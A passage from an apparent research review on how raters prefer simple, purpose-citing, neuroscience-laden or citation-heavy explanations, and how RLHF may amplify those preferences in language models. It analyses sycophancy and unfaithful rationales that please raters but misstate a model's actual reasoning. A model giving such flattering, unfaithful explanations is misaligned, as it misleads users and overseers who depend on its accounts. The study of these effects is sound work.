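The new studies show that forced choice does not fully explain the bias, since participants could write that both diseases were equally likely, and about a third of the answers were noncommittal. The word "satisfying" does not seem to be essential either. But the problems did not explain why some symptoms were unconfirmed, so people could still have reasoned that a symptom nobody had noticed was probably absent. Stephan's coffee stain removed most of the reason to make that inference, and most of the bias disappeared.

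The tally of 44 studies is less decisive than it sounds, because most of the studies come from the same researchers as the reply and because it counts a slight preference the same as a strong one. In five of the studies, the preference appeared only when the unchecked effect was rare. This supports the inferred-evidence account, but it also suggests people have no general dislike of untested predictions.

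The remaining tendency depends on the setting. Most people recognise a tie when the scale lets them report one. When they have to give a single answer, they usually favour the explanation with fewer unchecked effects. In the new studies, about nine in ten of the answers that took a side favoured that explanation. Khemlani and colleagues point out that real decisions often require a single answer. Comparisons of chatbot responses often do too, and raters are usually asked which response is better, which is closer to asking which is more "satisfying" than which is more "probable".

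### Known facts and untested commitments

When nausea is Cheryl's only known symptom, pregnancy and the virus both explain it, but pregnancy also predicts weight gain and tiredness, which nobody has checked. Once someone confirms those two symptoms, pregnancy explains three known facts and the virus still explains one. A person who prefers explanations that cover many known facts and make few untested predictions would choose the virus at first and pregnancy later, as Read and Marcus-Newhall's participants did. A person who merely thinks that viruses are more common could make the same choices.

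Probability theory supports only the preference for covering known facts. An explanation normally becomes more probable when it accounts for a known fact that its rival leaves unexplained, but an unchecked prediction doesn't change its probability. Johnson adds that people penalize an explanation for a failed prediction much more than they credit it for a successful one, even when they have no good reason to. Someone who writes explanations to please readers is therefore safest accounting for everything the reader already knows and predicting nothing else. The philosopher Karl Popper instead recommended hypotheses that make more predictions that could turn out false. A doctor needs such a prediction to tell Pythium from Vellereum.

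## Experiments on purpose and technical detail

People care what kind of cause an explanation cites, as well as how many causes it cites (simplicity) and how many effects it covers (breadth). They are drawn to explanations that cite a purpose, or details from a more basic science, such as the brain regions involved in a habit of thought. Either can belong in an accurate explanation, but either can also make a false or empty one more appealing.

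A *teleological explanation* cites a purpose, function or goal, as in "She opened the fridge to get some milk." "Trees produce oxygen so that animals can breathe" is a false teleological explanation, although trees do produce oxygen and animals do breathe it. Trees release oxygen as a by-product of making sugar and would do so even if there were no animals.

### Judging purposes in a few seconds

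Kelemen and Rosset (2009), in *The human function compunction*, tested whether adults accept more false explanations based on purpose when they have little time to think. Participants judged sentences under a tight time limit, a looser one or none. Those with a limit accepted significantly more of these explanations, such as that the sun radiates heat because warmth nurtures life. They made no more mistakes than the others on control sentences, such as that hills form because floodwater freezes, so haste had not simply made them careless.

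*Professional physical scientists display tenacious teleological tendencies* (Kelemen, Rottman and Seston, 2013) tests whether scientific training removes this weakness. Eighty physical scientists from leading American universities marked each of 100 sentences true or false. Half had just over three seconds per sentence, and the rest had no time limit. The table shows the mix of sentences, with examples from a later study that used the same procedure.

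| Kind of sentence | Number | Example | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a natural thing | 30 | Birds transfer seeds in order to help plants germinate | False |
| Physical cause | 20 | Soda fizzes because carbon dioxide gas is released | True |
| Physical cause | 30 | Oceans have waves because they contain a lot of saltwater | False |
| Purpose of a person or artefact | 10 | Women put on perfume in order to smell pleasant | True |
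| Purpose of a person or artefact | 10 | People chew food in order to strengthen their jaw muscles | False |

The first row is the test and the other 70 sentences are controls. Someone who answers "true" to everything when rushed will get the saltwater sentence wrong, and someone who rejects every purpose will get the perfume sentence wrong.

*The unscientific thinking that forever lingers in the minds of physics professors* (Jarrett, 2012) reports that the scientists accepted 15% of false purpose-based explanations when they had time and 29% when they had to hurry. Time pressure barely affected their answers to other false statements. Overall, they accepted 22% of the false purpose-based explanations, while students and members of the public accepted about half. In a second study, humanities scholars also accepted more of these explanations under time pressure. They accepted fewer than students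 did and about as many as the scientists. A long education seems to help people reject such explanations, but specialising in science doesn't seem to help further.

In *Cultural influences on the teleological stance*, Rottman, Zhu and colleagues repeated the task in Mandarin with 105 Chinese students, very few of whom believed in gods. They wanted to see whether the effect depends on growing up among people who believe in a creator. Students with a limit of 5.3 seconds accepted 14 percentage points more of the false purposes than students without a limit, and their error rate on the controls was 6 points higher. The difference between these two increases was only just significant (p = 0.041). Rottman and colleagues also mention a successful replication in Ireland and a failed, unpublished one of their own.

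### Do hurried answers reveal beliefs?

Kelemen and her colleagues think that people see purpose in nature by default, and that education masks this tendency without replacing it. On this view, the hurried scientists revealed a tendency they normally suppress. But a hurried reader might simply check whether each half of a sentence is true and skip the words that join them. This shortcut gives the wrong answer about trees and oxygen but the right one about hills and floodwater, because floodwater doesn't normally freeze. Some of the controls, such as the one about chewing, also join two true statements. A stricter test would compare the false purposes with only those controls.

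If people reject false purposes by suppressing a first impulse, those who are good at suppressing impulses should make fewer errors. Rottman and colleagues measured impulse control with the Stroop task, in which people name the colour of a word's ink while ignoring the word itself, and found no relationship with errors (a correlation of 0.06). Students who knew more biology and earth science did accept fewer false purposes (correlations of −0.35 and −0.30), so knowledge may matter more than impulse control.

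People may also agree with these sentences without meaning that nature has purposes. Some psychologists argue that such sentences appeal because they point out how things in nature depend on one another. Someone who agrees that earthworms tunnel in order to aerate the soil may only mean that the soil benefits. On this theory, Chinese students, whose culture puts more weight on relationships, should accept more of these sentences than Americans even with unlimited time. Rottman and colleagues found hints of the opposite. De Smedt and De Cruz draw on Immanuel Kant, who held that people can use the idea of purpose to guide the study of living things without making a claim about how nature came to be as it is.

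Which of these accounts is right matters little for preference training, because a rater who accepts a false purpose has the same effect on the reward model whether they believe it or read it too fast. Raters don't usually have a three-second limit, but they often have a lot to read. Someone who spends two minutes comparing two responses of 20 sentences each has three seconds per sentence. Unlike the scientists, they can slow down at a suspicious sentence, but they first have to notice it. Most raters also know less about the subject than the scientists did, and even the scientists accepted about twice as many false purposes when they had to hurry.

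### Explaining what a car did

Accepting a false purpose is different from preferring an explanation because it cites a purpose. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) studied preferences more directly by having people rate explanations that others had written. The researchers made 14 short animations of traffic seen from above, with one car in blue. Each of 54 people watched seven of them and answered several prompts about the blue car, including why it took these actions over others to reach its goal and how the scene had influenced it. Another prompt was to suggest changes to the scene that would make the car act differently, which produces *counterfactual* explanations, such as that the car would not have stopped if nobody had been crossing.

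Another 382 people then rated the 986 explanations for satisfaction, completeness and detail. These three ratings were so closely related that the researchers averaged them into a single quality score. In one clip, the car turns right and stops at a crossing. When the prompt was about the car's goal, an explanation that it did so to obey the law and keep the pedestrians safe scored 4.8 out of 5, while "It just followed the directions" scored 2.06. When the prompt was about influences, an explanation that mentioned the two pedestrians and the sharp turn scored 4.78.

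On average, the prompts about goals and influences produced equally good explanations, which were slightly better than those from the counterfactual prompt (coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10 in the statistical model). Part of that gap may be because the counterfactual prompt contained no request for an explanation.

Purpose mattered more when the researchers looked at the explanations' content. Raters also judged how far each explanation referred to the car's goals, desires or intentions. This predicted quality better than anything else the researchers measured, including the number of causes and references to other road users' actions, the road layout or traffic laws. It was also the best predictor of whether raters thought the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car. The pattern held even for explanations written in response to the other prompts.

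This evidence is weaker because the same person judged both the quality of an explanation and how much it referred to goals. Someone who liked an explanation may have rated it generously on everything. Comparing the prompts is a better test of cause and effect because the researchers controlled them, and in that comparison purpose had no advantage over mechanism. But 73% of the explanations mixed at least two kinds, so the prompts did not cleanly separate purpose from mechanism.

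Gyevnar and colleagues told half of the writers that the car was self-driving and let the rest assume it had a human driver. This made no difference to the ratings or to how much purpose the raters saw in the explanations. The experiment shows that raters had no objection to a machine having goals. It doesn't show whether they would judge the same sentence differently if it were about a person, because the questions about quality and trust all referred to a self-driving car.

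People don't always prefer explanations that cite a machine's purpose. In earlier experiments, Celar and Byrne used a simple program that decided whether someone had drunk too much to drive. People found it more satisfying to learn that three units of alcohol would have kept the person under the limit than that five units had put them over it. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people treat a car in traffic as an agent with goals, but have no reason to treat a simple rule about alcohol that way.

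### When a purpose is the right explanation

A purpose accurately explains what a system did if the system has a goal and that goal influenced its choice of action. For example, a route planner finds another way to the same destination if a road closes, and it chooses a different route if the destination changes, even when the roads are the same. The destination is therefore a cause of the route, and knowing it lets a person predict where the car will end up after an unexpected detour. Gyevnar and colleagues describe such causes as robust to changes in circumstances.

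A rock that rolls down a hill also ends up at the bottom, but it stops if a wall is in the way. The bottom of the hill plays no part in determining the rock's path, so it is false to say that the rock rolled in order to get there.

It is reasonable to explain hearts and telephones by what they do, even though neither chooses anything. *Functional explanation and the function of explanation* (Lombrozo and Carey, 2006) starts from the philosopher Larry Wright's view that a function explains why a thing exists only if the thing is there because it has that effect. People make telephones because telephones allow communication. Animals have hearts because ancestors whose hearts pumped blood survived to have offspring. Rain helps plants grow, but this doesn't explain why rain exists, because it would fall even where nothing grows. In the experiments, people accepted a purpose as an explanation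 only when it had helped to bring about the thing being explained. People therefore seem to apply roughly the right test when they have time to think.

Some false explanations are hard to reject even without time pressure. One of the false sentences in the speeded task was that germs mutate in order to become drug resistant. Resistance does explain why resistant germs become common in a patient who takes antibiotics, since the others die. But it doesn't explain why the mutations occurred, because mutations happen whether or not they help. A rater who knows some biology might accept the sentence because it is close to the truth.

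A purpose can also be real without having driven a particular decision. Suppose a bank uses a statistical model to screen loan applications and tells a rejected applicant that it wants to avoid losses. The bank does have that goal, but the applicant still doesn't know whether the rejection was due to their income, their debts or an error in their records. A self-driving car might brake at a crossing because of a faulty sensor. An explanation that it stopped to protect the pedestrians would sound excellent but be unfaithful. Gyevnar and colleagues could not test for this, since their participants explained an animation without knowing how any program had chosen the car's moves. They also leave open whether explanations that cite goals help people predict what a car will do, and they warn that saying what the car "wanted" could draw attention away from its designers.

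### Irrelevant neuroscience

In 2008, Weisberg, Keil and colleagues studied a different kind of appeal, which they called the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations. They wrote a good and a bad explanation for each of 18 findings from psychology. One finding was the "curse of knowledge", in which people who know a fact overestimate how many others know it. The good explanation was that people have trouble switching to another person's point of view. The bad one was that people make more mistakes when they judge what others know, which only restates the finding. Some participants also read that brain scans linked the curse to frontal lobe circuits known to be involved in self-knowledge. This detail is about where in the brain something happens and doesn't help explain why people make the error.

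The participants were 81 novices, 22 students in a neuroscience class and 48 experts. All three groups rated the good explanations above the bad ones. The irrelevant neuroscience raised the ratings of bad explanations among novices and students but not among experts. Experts rated the good explanations lower when the neuroscience was included.

Adding a sentence about the brain also makes an explanation longer, and people tend to like longer explanations. In *Deconstructing the Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations*, Weisberg, Taylor and Hopkins (2015) found that length and neuroscience independently raised ratings among 322 participants. Another 255 people chose between a good explanation and a bad one, much as raters choose between chatbot responses. They usually chose the good explanation, except when only the bad one mentioned the brain. Plain references to "brain scans" worked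 as well as "fMRI imaging", so the effect differs from a taste for jargon, which Bharadwaj and colleagues tested in reward models. Pictures don't seem to be responsible either. Fernandez-Duque, Evans and colleagues (2015) found that irrelevant neuroscience made both good and circular explanations more appealing to students, and that adding images of brain activity had no further effect.

The size of the effect depends on the reader and on the finding being explained. *Replicating the 'seductive allure of neuroscience explanations' effect in a classroom experiment* (Väth, von Petersdorff and colleagues, 2024) reports a preregistered online study of 430 people, from people without a high school diploma to professors of neuroscience. Irrelevant neuroscience raised ratings mainly among people with less expertise. On a scale from −3 to 3, good explanations averaged 0.89 and bad ones 0.20, a small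 gap given that the bad ones explained nothing. Ratings varied about as much from one finding to another as between good and bad explanations.

Väth and colleagues also had data from 887 biology and biochemistry students, who had rated explanations of the curse of knowledge in class over many years. On a scale from −2 to 2, the good explanation scored 0.83 without neuroscience and 0.28 with it, while the bad one scored close to zero either way. This is a single example, and university students in biology may be harder to impress than most people. But the result shows that an irrelevant detail can also count against an explanation.

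Väth and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 60 experiments with 13,800 participants, which found that adding neuroscience to material had a mild but highly significant effect on how laypeople judged it. The effect was stronger when people could compare the same material with and without neuroscience, and when they rated how satisfied they were rather than how convinced. Raters in preference training usually work under similar conditions.

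### Detail from a more basic science

Neuroscience may make explanations of psychology more appealing because it describes the parts that make up a mind. If so, chemistry should make explanations of biology more appealing too. *Examining the Specificity of the Seductive Allure Effect* (Hopkins, Weisberg and Taylor, 2016) tested this with findings from six fields, ranked from top to bottom: social science, psychology, neuroscience, biology, chemistry and physics. Each finding had a good and a bad explanation, both written with and without irrelevant detail from the next field down. For physics, the detail concerned smaller particles or more fundamental forces. The versions of each explanation differed by at most four words in length, so length could not explain the results.

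One finding was that male anole lizards bob their heads faster when they see another male, even if no female is near. The good explanation was that males defend territory and bob their heads as a sign of aggression. The bad one was that they are looking for mates and that head-bobbing is common in the mating season, which doesn't explain why another male's presence matters. Either explanation could end with the remark that aggression is associated with higher levels of testosterone and other hormones.

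On a scale from −3 to 3, the 259 participants gave explanations with the lower-level detail an average of 1.26 and those without it 1.04. In the statistical model, the detail raised ratings by 0.21 points (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.42), while good explanations scored 1.27 points higher than bad ones, a difference about six times as large. The detail raised ratings of bad explanations most among people recruited online, from 0.52 to 0.99, still well below the 1.71 they gave to good explanations without the detail. But people liked social science explanations less when they contained irrelevant psychology. Participants saw psychology as more rigorous and prestigious than social science, so the prestige of the lower-level field can't fully explain the detail's effect.

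In a follow-up, *Does expertise moderate the seductive allure of reductive explanations?* (2019), the same researchers recruited 580 people with graduate training in science or philosophy. According to Väth and colleagues, these experts rated good explanations 1.53 on average and bad ones −0.66. This 2.19-point gap is much larger than the gap among the 259 earlier participants.

Later attempts to reproduce the general effect have failed. Wilson, Lonergan and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reductive Information Increase Satisfaction With Scientific Explanations?*, ran three preregistered online experiments with similar and sometimes identical materials, and found the effect in none of them. They suggest that it is weaker than researchers had thought and may be changing over time. FORRT's *The seductive allure is a reductive allure*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists an earlier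 failure by a student project (p = 0.376). That project also found no significant difference between good and bad explanations (p = 0.062). This difference is usually large, so the project was probably not sensitive enough to detect a small effect. The experiments by Wilson and colleagues are harder to dismiss. The original effect was only a fifth of a point, with an interval that nearly included zero, so it could easily fail to appear again. There is good evidence that irrelevant neuroscience makes explanations of psychology more appealing to non-experts, but it is doubtful that lower-level detail does so across the sciences.

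### Explaining a thing by its own properties

In the lizard explanation, the testosterone is inside the animal and the rival male that sets off the head-bobbing is outside it. In *Historical and experimental evidence that inherent properties are overweighted*, Horne, Kobaş and Cimpian (2025) found that people who explain something unfamiliar give too much weight to its inherent properties and too little to its context and relations to other things. For example, someone might explain a stone's fall by its heaviness and overlook the attraction between the stone and the Earth. The bias appeared in seven experiments with 1,673 adults and children and in two with 275 scientists from leading departments. Horne and colleagues also found it in the history of Western science, where early explanations tended to cite inherent properties and later ones included external factors more consistently.

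They trace the bias to limits on attention and memory, which narrow the range of hypotheses that people consider at first. A thing's own properties are easier to recall than its surroundings. This account concerns the explanations people come up with, which may not be the ones they would rate highly. A rater who reads about the rival male doesn't have to think of it unaided. But if a response leaves out the surroundings, a rater with the same bias is unlikely to notice the omission.

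## Theory: what these preferences predict for trained models

Most of the preferences in these experiments are moderate, so their effect on a trained model depends on how far preference training enlarges them.

### How optimisation enlarges a preference

Let π₀(y) be the probability that the starting model gives response y, π(y) the probability after training, and r(y) the response's score. RLHF, with its penalty for moving away from the starting model, tries to maximise

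average of r(y) − β × average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)),

where both averages are over the responses that the trained model produces and β is the strength of the penalty.

Suppose training has found the best balance. Shifting a little probability from one response to another then gains nothing, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every response. Its worth on response y is r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − β. Setting this equal to a constant and rearranging gives

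π(y) ∝ π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β).

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a full proof that the best policy multiplies each output's starting probability by a weight that grows exponentially with its score, r(y). DPO trains toward the same policy, since it replaces the score with this formula solved for r(y).

For two responses A and B, the constant cancels, and training multiplies the odds of A against B by exp((r(A) − r(B))/β). If 60% of raters prefer a neat but false rationale A to an accurate rationale B, the Bradley-Terry model gives exp(r(A) − r(B)) = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Training therefore multiplies the odds of the false rationale against the accurate one by 1.5^(1/β).

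Suppose the starting model gives the false rationale 30% of the time and the accurate one 70%, so the odds of the false rationale are 0.43. At β = 1, training raises the odds to 0.64, and the model gives the false rationale 39% of the time. At β = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰ ≈ 58, to about 25, and the model gives the false rationale 96% of the time.

Neither result matches the raters' 60%. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that, even if the reward model represents the raters perfectly, the trained model reproduces their split only if β is 1 and the two responses started out equally likely. With no penalty, the model would always give a response that 51% of raters prefer. With β = 0.01, a 51% preference for the false rationale would raise its probability from 30% to 96%.

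GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, stress that this concentration follows from the objective, so a better training algorithm would not prevent it. They give β = 0.001 as an example of a weak penalty. How weak a given β is depends on the scale of the scores, because doubling every score has the same effect as halving β.

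Best-of-N selection is even less sensitive to how strongly raters prefer one rationale, because it uses only the ranking of the scores. If the false rationale scores higher, the system returns the accurate one only when all N samples are accurate. If 30% of the model's samples give the false rationale, the system returns it 1 − 0.7⁴ ≈ 76% of the time with four samples and 97% with ten, whether 51% or 90% of raters prefer it.

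### When a trait spreads

Real models can give countless responses to a prompt, so it is more useful to ask whether a trait, such as citing a single cause, becomes more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyzes this for agreement with a user's false belief, but the same mathematics applies to any trait. The trait spreads if the starting model's responses with the trait have a higher average weight, exp(r/β), than its responses without it. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the trait's starting share. A model that almost never gives the false rationale is therefore partly protected, and from a starting share of 0.1%, the 60% preference would raise it to only about 5% at β = 0.1.

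Raters can prefer a trait in most comparisons without training making it more common. Suppose a model has ten equally likely neat rationales and one careful one. Nine of the neat ones beat the careful one 60% of the time, but the tenth contains a glaring error and wins only 1% of the time. The neat rationales win 54% of these comparisons overall, but their average score is about 0.09 below the careful one's because the tenth loses so heavily. Under a very strong penalty, only average scores matter, so training would make neat rationales slightly rarer.

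In this example, though, the protection disappears once β falls below about 10. Stronger optimisation nearly eliminates the rationale with the glaring error and favours the other nine, so neat rationales become more common overall. This kind of training teaches a model to avoid errors that raters can see.

Shapira and colleagues tested their account with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, public reward models scored 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, best-of-N selection produced more agreement as N grew, and on the others it produced less, as the theory predicts. However, the experiment tested agreement, not explanations.

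The closest precedent for deriving a model's habits from a human preference is *Verbalized Sampling*, which studies the preference for familiar text. It used 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had given equal marks for correctness, and estimated how much raters' judgments of helpfulness depended on the probability a base model (one that has had only the first round of training) assigned to the text. The estimated weight α was 0.57 with one base model and 0.65 with another. When responses are equally good in other respects, the formula raises their starting probabilities to the power 1 + α/β. With α = 0.57, two responses that start at odds of 2 to 1 end at about 3 to 1 if β = 1, and about 100 to 1 if β = 0.1. These figures are only illustrative, because the weights were estimated from the average probability per fragment of text, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response.

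A preference for familiar text could itself reduce accuracy. The false story about the aeroplane wing is familiar, so people may prefer it for that reason as well as for its tidiness.

### Why real training departs from the formula

The formula assumes unlimited data for the reward model, exact optimisation and a language model that can represent any set of probabilities. Developers usually stop training well before the optimum, which leaves the model closer to where it started. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the training target is still distorted.

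Other departures could make matters worse. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses rewards that only mark an answer right or wrong. If the language model can't represent the ideal mixture of valid answers, a weak penalty can push it towards a handful of them. Pan and colleagues point out that as training changes the language model, its responses become less like those that developers used to fit the reward model. The reward model's scores may then no longer reflect what raters would choose.

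Training also does not always narrow what a model produces. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models give more varied outputs than the target they should match. It also cites evidence that some model families lose most of their variety when they learn from example answers, before any preference training. Someone who compares a finished chatbot with its base model could therefore blame raters for a change that the example answers caused. The formula predicts the direction of a change better than its size.

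### When accuracy wins

Some raters check what they read, and this can reverse the result. Suppose that raters who check choose the false rationale 5% of the time and that the others choose it 70% of the time. If a share c of raters check, the false rationale wins

0.05c + 0.70(1 − c) = 0.70 − 0.65c

of the comparisons. This is more than half only when c is below 0.20/0.65, or about 31%.

Near this threshold, a small change in how many raters check can determine what the model learns. If 20% check, the false rationale wins 57% of comparisons, and with β = 0.1 its share rises from 30% to 88%. If 40% check, it wins 44%, and its share falls from 30% to 4%.

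The threshold depends on how appealing the false rationale is and how reliable the checkers are. If raters who don't check choose the false rationale 55% of the time, 10% of raters must check. If they choose it 90% of the time, 47% must check. If the checkers in the original example chose the false rationale 30% of the time instead of 5%, half the raters would have to check.

All these numbers are invented, and the real shares must vary widely between subjects. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is worse when the same person writes the prompt and judges the responses, as users do when they vote, because someone who holds a misconception may reward an answer that contains it.

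Checking also helps only if the reward model learns to distinguish true claims from false ones. If it can't do this for claims about aerodynamics, it can't apply the checkers' verdicts to new responses and will have to rely on features it can detect, such as tidiness. Almost no raters can check whether a rationale is faithful, so training should favour the more appealing rationale, even if only a few raters find it more appealing.

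### The predictions

Each preference yields a prediction about how preference training should change a model's rationales when they are compared on the same questions and at equal length. In the table, "inference" marks a prediction that nobody has tested on trained models.

| What people prefer | Predicted change in rationales | When it costs accuracy | What would refute it | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
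| Few unexplained causes, when choosing between rival diagnoses | More rationales trace everything to one root cause | The true causes are separate, and the single cause is much rarer | On cases with two known causes, the model names both as often as before | Inference |
| Several causes, when each could contribute to the outcome | Rationales list more contributing causes | Some of the added causes are false | The number of causes does not rise | Inference |
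| Covering the known facts | Rationales account for more of the facts they mention and omit those that don't fit | An omitted fact counts against the explanation | The model mentions awkward facts as often as before | Inference |
| Few unchecked predictions | Rationales favour causes with few further effects | The true cause has many effects that nobody has checked | Given two equally probable causes, the model shows no growing preference for the narrower one | Inference |
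| Purposes | More rationales cite a goal or function | The purpose did not help to produce the thing or the decision | False purposes become no more common | Inference |
| Detail from a more basic science | More explanations of behaviour mention the brain without needing to | The detail hides a missing or circular explanation | Experts find no more irrelevant detail than before | Partly tested: reward models favour jargon, which is a related feature |

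The first two rows list opposite predictions, but for different kinds of questions. A user who asks what is wrong with a car wants a diagnosis, while one who asks why a war began will expect several causes. If the effect on diagnoses also appeared in answers about the war, the psychological findings would be a poor guide to how trained models explain things.

The evidence about human preferences is weakest for the last row, at least for sciences other than neuroscience. If people who seem to prefer single causes really prefer text that is easy to process, the first row's prediction could fail even if rationales still became smoother and more familiar.

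A failed prediction would be weak evidence against the theory if the starting model rarely produced the trait, or if the raters who supplied the data didn't share the preference. A successful prediction would also be weak evidence on its own, because rationales could change for many reasons. The evidence would be stronger if the change grew as developers weakened the penalty or sampled more responses, and if it disappeared when they trained on pairs where raters showed no such preference.

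### The case that these preferences favour the truth

The formula amplifies good preferences as much as bad ones. If 60% of raters chose the accurate rationale, the same calculation would raise that rationale's share from 30% to 96%. The case for concern therefore depends on the claim that people's preferences lead them away from the truth, and there is a serious argument that they mostly don't.

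Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2020), in *From Probability to Consilience*, argue that explanatory values are the parts of a sound probability calculation. Taking logarithms turns the product of prior probability and fit in Bayes' rule into a sum, which they divide into several terms. *Descriptiveness* is how well the explanation predicts each fact separately. *Co-explanation* is how much better it predicts the facts together than it would if they were unrelated. The remaining terms don't depend on the evidence and include simplicity, *power* (making definite predictions) and *unification* (predicting that facts will go together).

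Suppose half of the people with one disease have both a fever and a rash, and the other half have neither. A second disease causes each symptom in half of its patients, independently. Each symptom is equally likely under either disease, so the two diseases have the same descriptiveness. But both symptoms occur together in half of patients with the first disease and in only a quarter of patients with the second. Co-explanation measures this twofold advantage for the first disease, so someone who likes explanations that tie facts together is responding to real evidence.

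If people gave every term its proper weight, their preference for an explanation would match its probability. Training on their choices would then push a model towards the most probable explanation, and stronger optimisation would make the model more accurate. People seem to rely on simplicity mainly when they lack better evidence. Lombrozo reports that adults showed no preference for the simpler explanation in a version of the disease problem designed for children, which had clearer numbers and mechanisms. Her review also describes simulations in which giving extra credit to good explanations outperforms Bayes' rule in the short term. Bayes' rule minimises average error in the long run, but someone who needs to be roughly right soon may have a different goal.

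Wojtowicz and DeDeo accept that people can get the weights wrong. They suggest that conspiracy theorists overvalue co-explanation relative to simplicity, so a hidden plot linking many odd facts seems a better explanation than several accidents. They interpret Lombrozo's alien-diagnosis results as a fixed penalty for elaborate explanations, and the preference for few unchecked predictions as counting unification against an explanation.

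How much a wrong weight matters depends on how much more probable one explanation is than the other. Lombrozo estimated a bias of about four to one in favour of the single disease. With that bias, raters choose the single disease at odds of 2 to 1 when the pair of diseases is twice as probable. If a model starts out equally likely to give either diagnosis, training at β = 0.1 raises its odds of giving the less probable one to about 1,000 to 1. But if the pair is ten times as probable, raters choose it at odds of 2.5 to 1, and the trained model gives it almost every time. Training on biased raters leads to the wrong answer only when the pair is between one and four times as probable as the single disease. Nobody knows how many of the questions that people ask chatbots fall in that range.

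This is a good defence of the preferences for simplicity and for covering known facts. It's a weaker defence of the preference for irrelevant neuroscience, which doesn't make the evidence any more probable. It also assumes that the evidence is fixed while people choose between explanations, whereas a chatbot's response usually supplies much of the evidence and can leave out facts that don't fit. Even a perfect judge of probability would be judging claims about the world, and so would reward world accuracy but could still prefer an unfaithful rationale with sound reasoning to a faithful one that describes a shortcut.

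### Biases that people don't share

The derivation assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' preferences. If it doesn't, the human experiments may predict the wrong changes. Suppose people choose a technical version of a rationale 40% of the time, but the reward model scores it as though 70% did. At β = 1, the raters' preference would lower the technical version's share from 30% to 22%, but the reward model's scores would raise it to 50%.

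Reward models can favour features that people don't. When Bharadwaj and colleagues exaggerated features such as jargon and vagueness, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12 on average) and positively with a reward model's (0.36). For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half the time. Vague claims are hard to prove false, so a rise in rationales that avoid testable predictions could come from the reward model even if raters would have preferred specific claims. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found that even strong reward models favour the styles of particular language models. Correcting a single bias may not be enough, because optimisation can shift to other features correlated with it, as *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues.

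Some of these leanings come from the language model that developers turn into a reward model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, compared ten reward models built on Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama families of language models. Two of them had been trained by the same developer on the same preference data. When they scored one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest, while the one built on Llama favored "Freedom". Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models under identical conditions and found that the difference was hard to remove with more data.

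They studied single words about values, but the same method could test whether biases in explanations come from human preferences or from the reward models. Researchers could fit reward models to the same human judgments, starting from different language models, then use each one to train a copy of the same chatbot. If human preferences are responsible, all the copies should shift towards single causes or purposes, roughly in line with how often raters chose them. If the reward models are responsible, the copies should shift in different directions, or all shift towards something the raters didn't prefer.

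## Preference records and the reward models fitted to them

Researchers can find evidence of what people reward in the records of their choices, without fitting a reward model. They add features of the responses, such as length or number of citations, to the Bradley-Terry model. A feature gets a positive coefficient if responses tend to win when they have more of it than their rivals. This doesn't establish why they win. Longer responses may win because people like length, or because they contain more useful information. To find out which, researchers have to change one feature of a response and keep the rest the same, as they have done in tests of reward models and AI judges.

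### Citations that don't support the claim

A citation makes a claim look well supported whether or not the source is relevant. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied this effect in *Search Arena*, using a site where visitors ask two anonymous chatbots with web search the same question and vote for the better response. The site collected about 12,600 votes in seven weeks. For roughly 800 conversations, the researchers used a language model to split the responses into separate claims and check whether the web page cited for each claim supported it, contradicted it or was irrelevant.

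Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.29 and irrelevant ones had 0.27. If two responses are otherwise evenly matched, a one-unit lead in supporting citations, on the analysis's normalised scale, raises a response's chance of winning from 50% to 57.2%. The same lead in irrelevant citations raises it to 56.7%. Contradicting citations had no significant effect. Voters would have had to read the source to notice that many of the irrelevant citations were irrelevant, because some pointed to a source on a related topic and others came after a claim that departed slightly from what the source said.

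Voters also favoured longer responses (0.33), although length mattered about half as much when they wanted to look up a fact (0.16). They slightly favoured responses that cited social media (0.06) and slightly disfavoured those that cited Wikipedia (−0.07). Miroyan and colleagues found that Wikipedia articles were often too broad for the question, or too old when the question was about recent events, so this result need not mean that people distrust reliable sources.

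Scientists who judged answers about their own fields had different preferences. In *SciArena*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 20,832 votes on answers to questions about the scientific literature, starting with 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. Voters favored answers with supporting citations (coefficient 0.155) and disfavored those with citations that were irrelevant or contradicted the claim (−0.154). The number of citations hardly mattered (0.04), and length (0.14) mattered less than half as much as on Search Arena.

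Expertise is the obvious explanation, and it would fit the finding that irrelevant neuroscience impresses novices but not experts. But the two studies differ in several other ways:

- Zhao and colleagues put irrelevant and contradicting citations in one category. If researchers punished contradictions severely and didn't mind irrelevant citations, the combined coefficient could still be negative.
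- Both models in SciArena worked from the same 30 passages and abstracts. On Search Arena, each model did its own search, so a response with many citations, even badly placed ones, may have come from a model that had read more and answered better.
- SciArena removed formatting such as bold text and bullet points, which left voters with less to go on besides the content.
- The 102 researchers had an hour of training before they started. Search Arena's voters were visitors to a public website.

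To isolate the effect of expertise, someone would have to show the same responses to both groups and count irrelevant citations separately.

A later study complicates the finding that the number of citations hardly matters to researchers. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes and separated the number of citations in a response from their diversity, which they define as

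−Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ,

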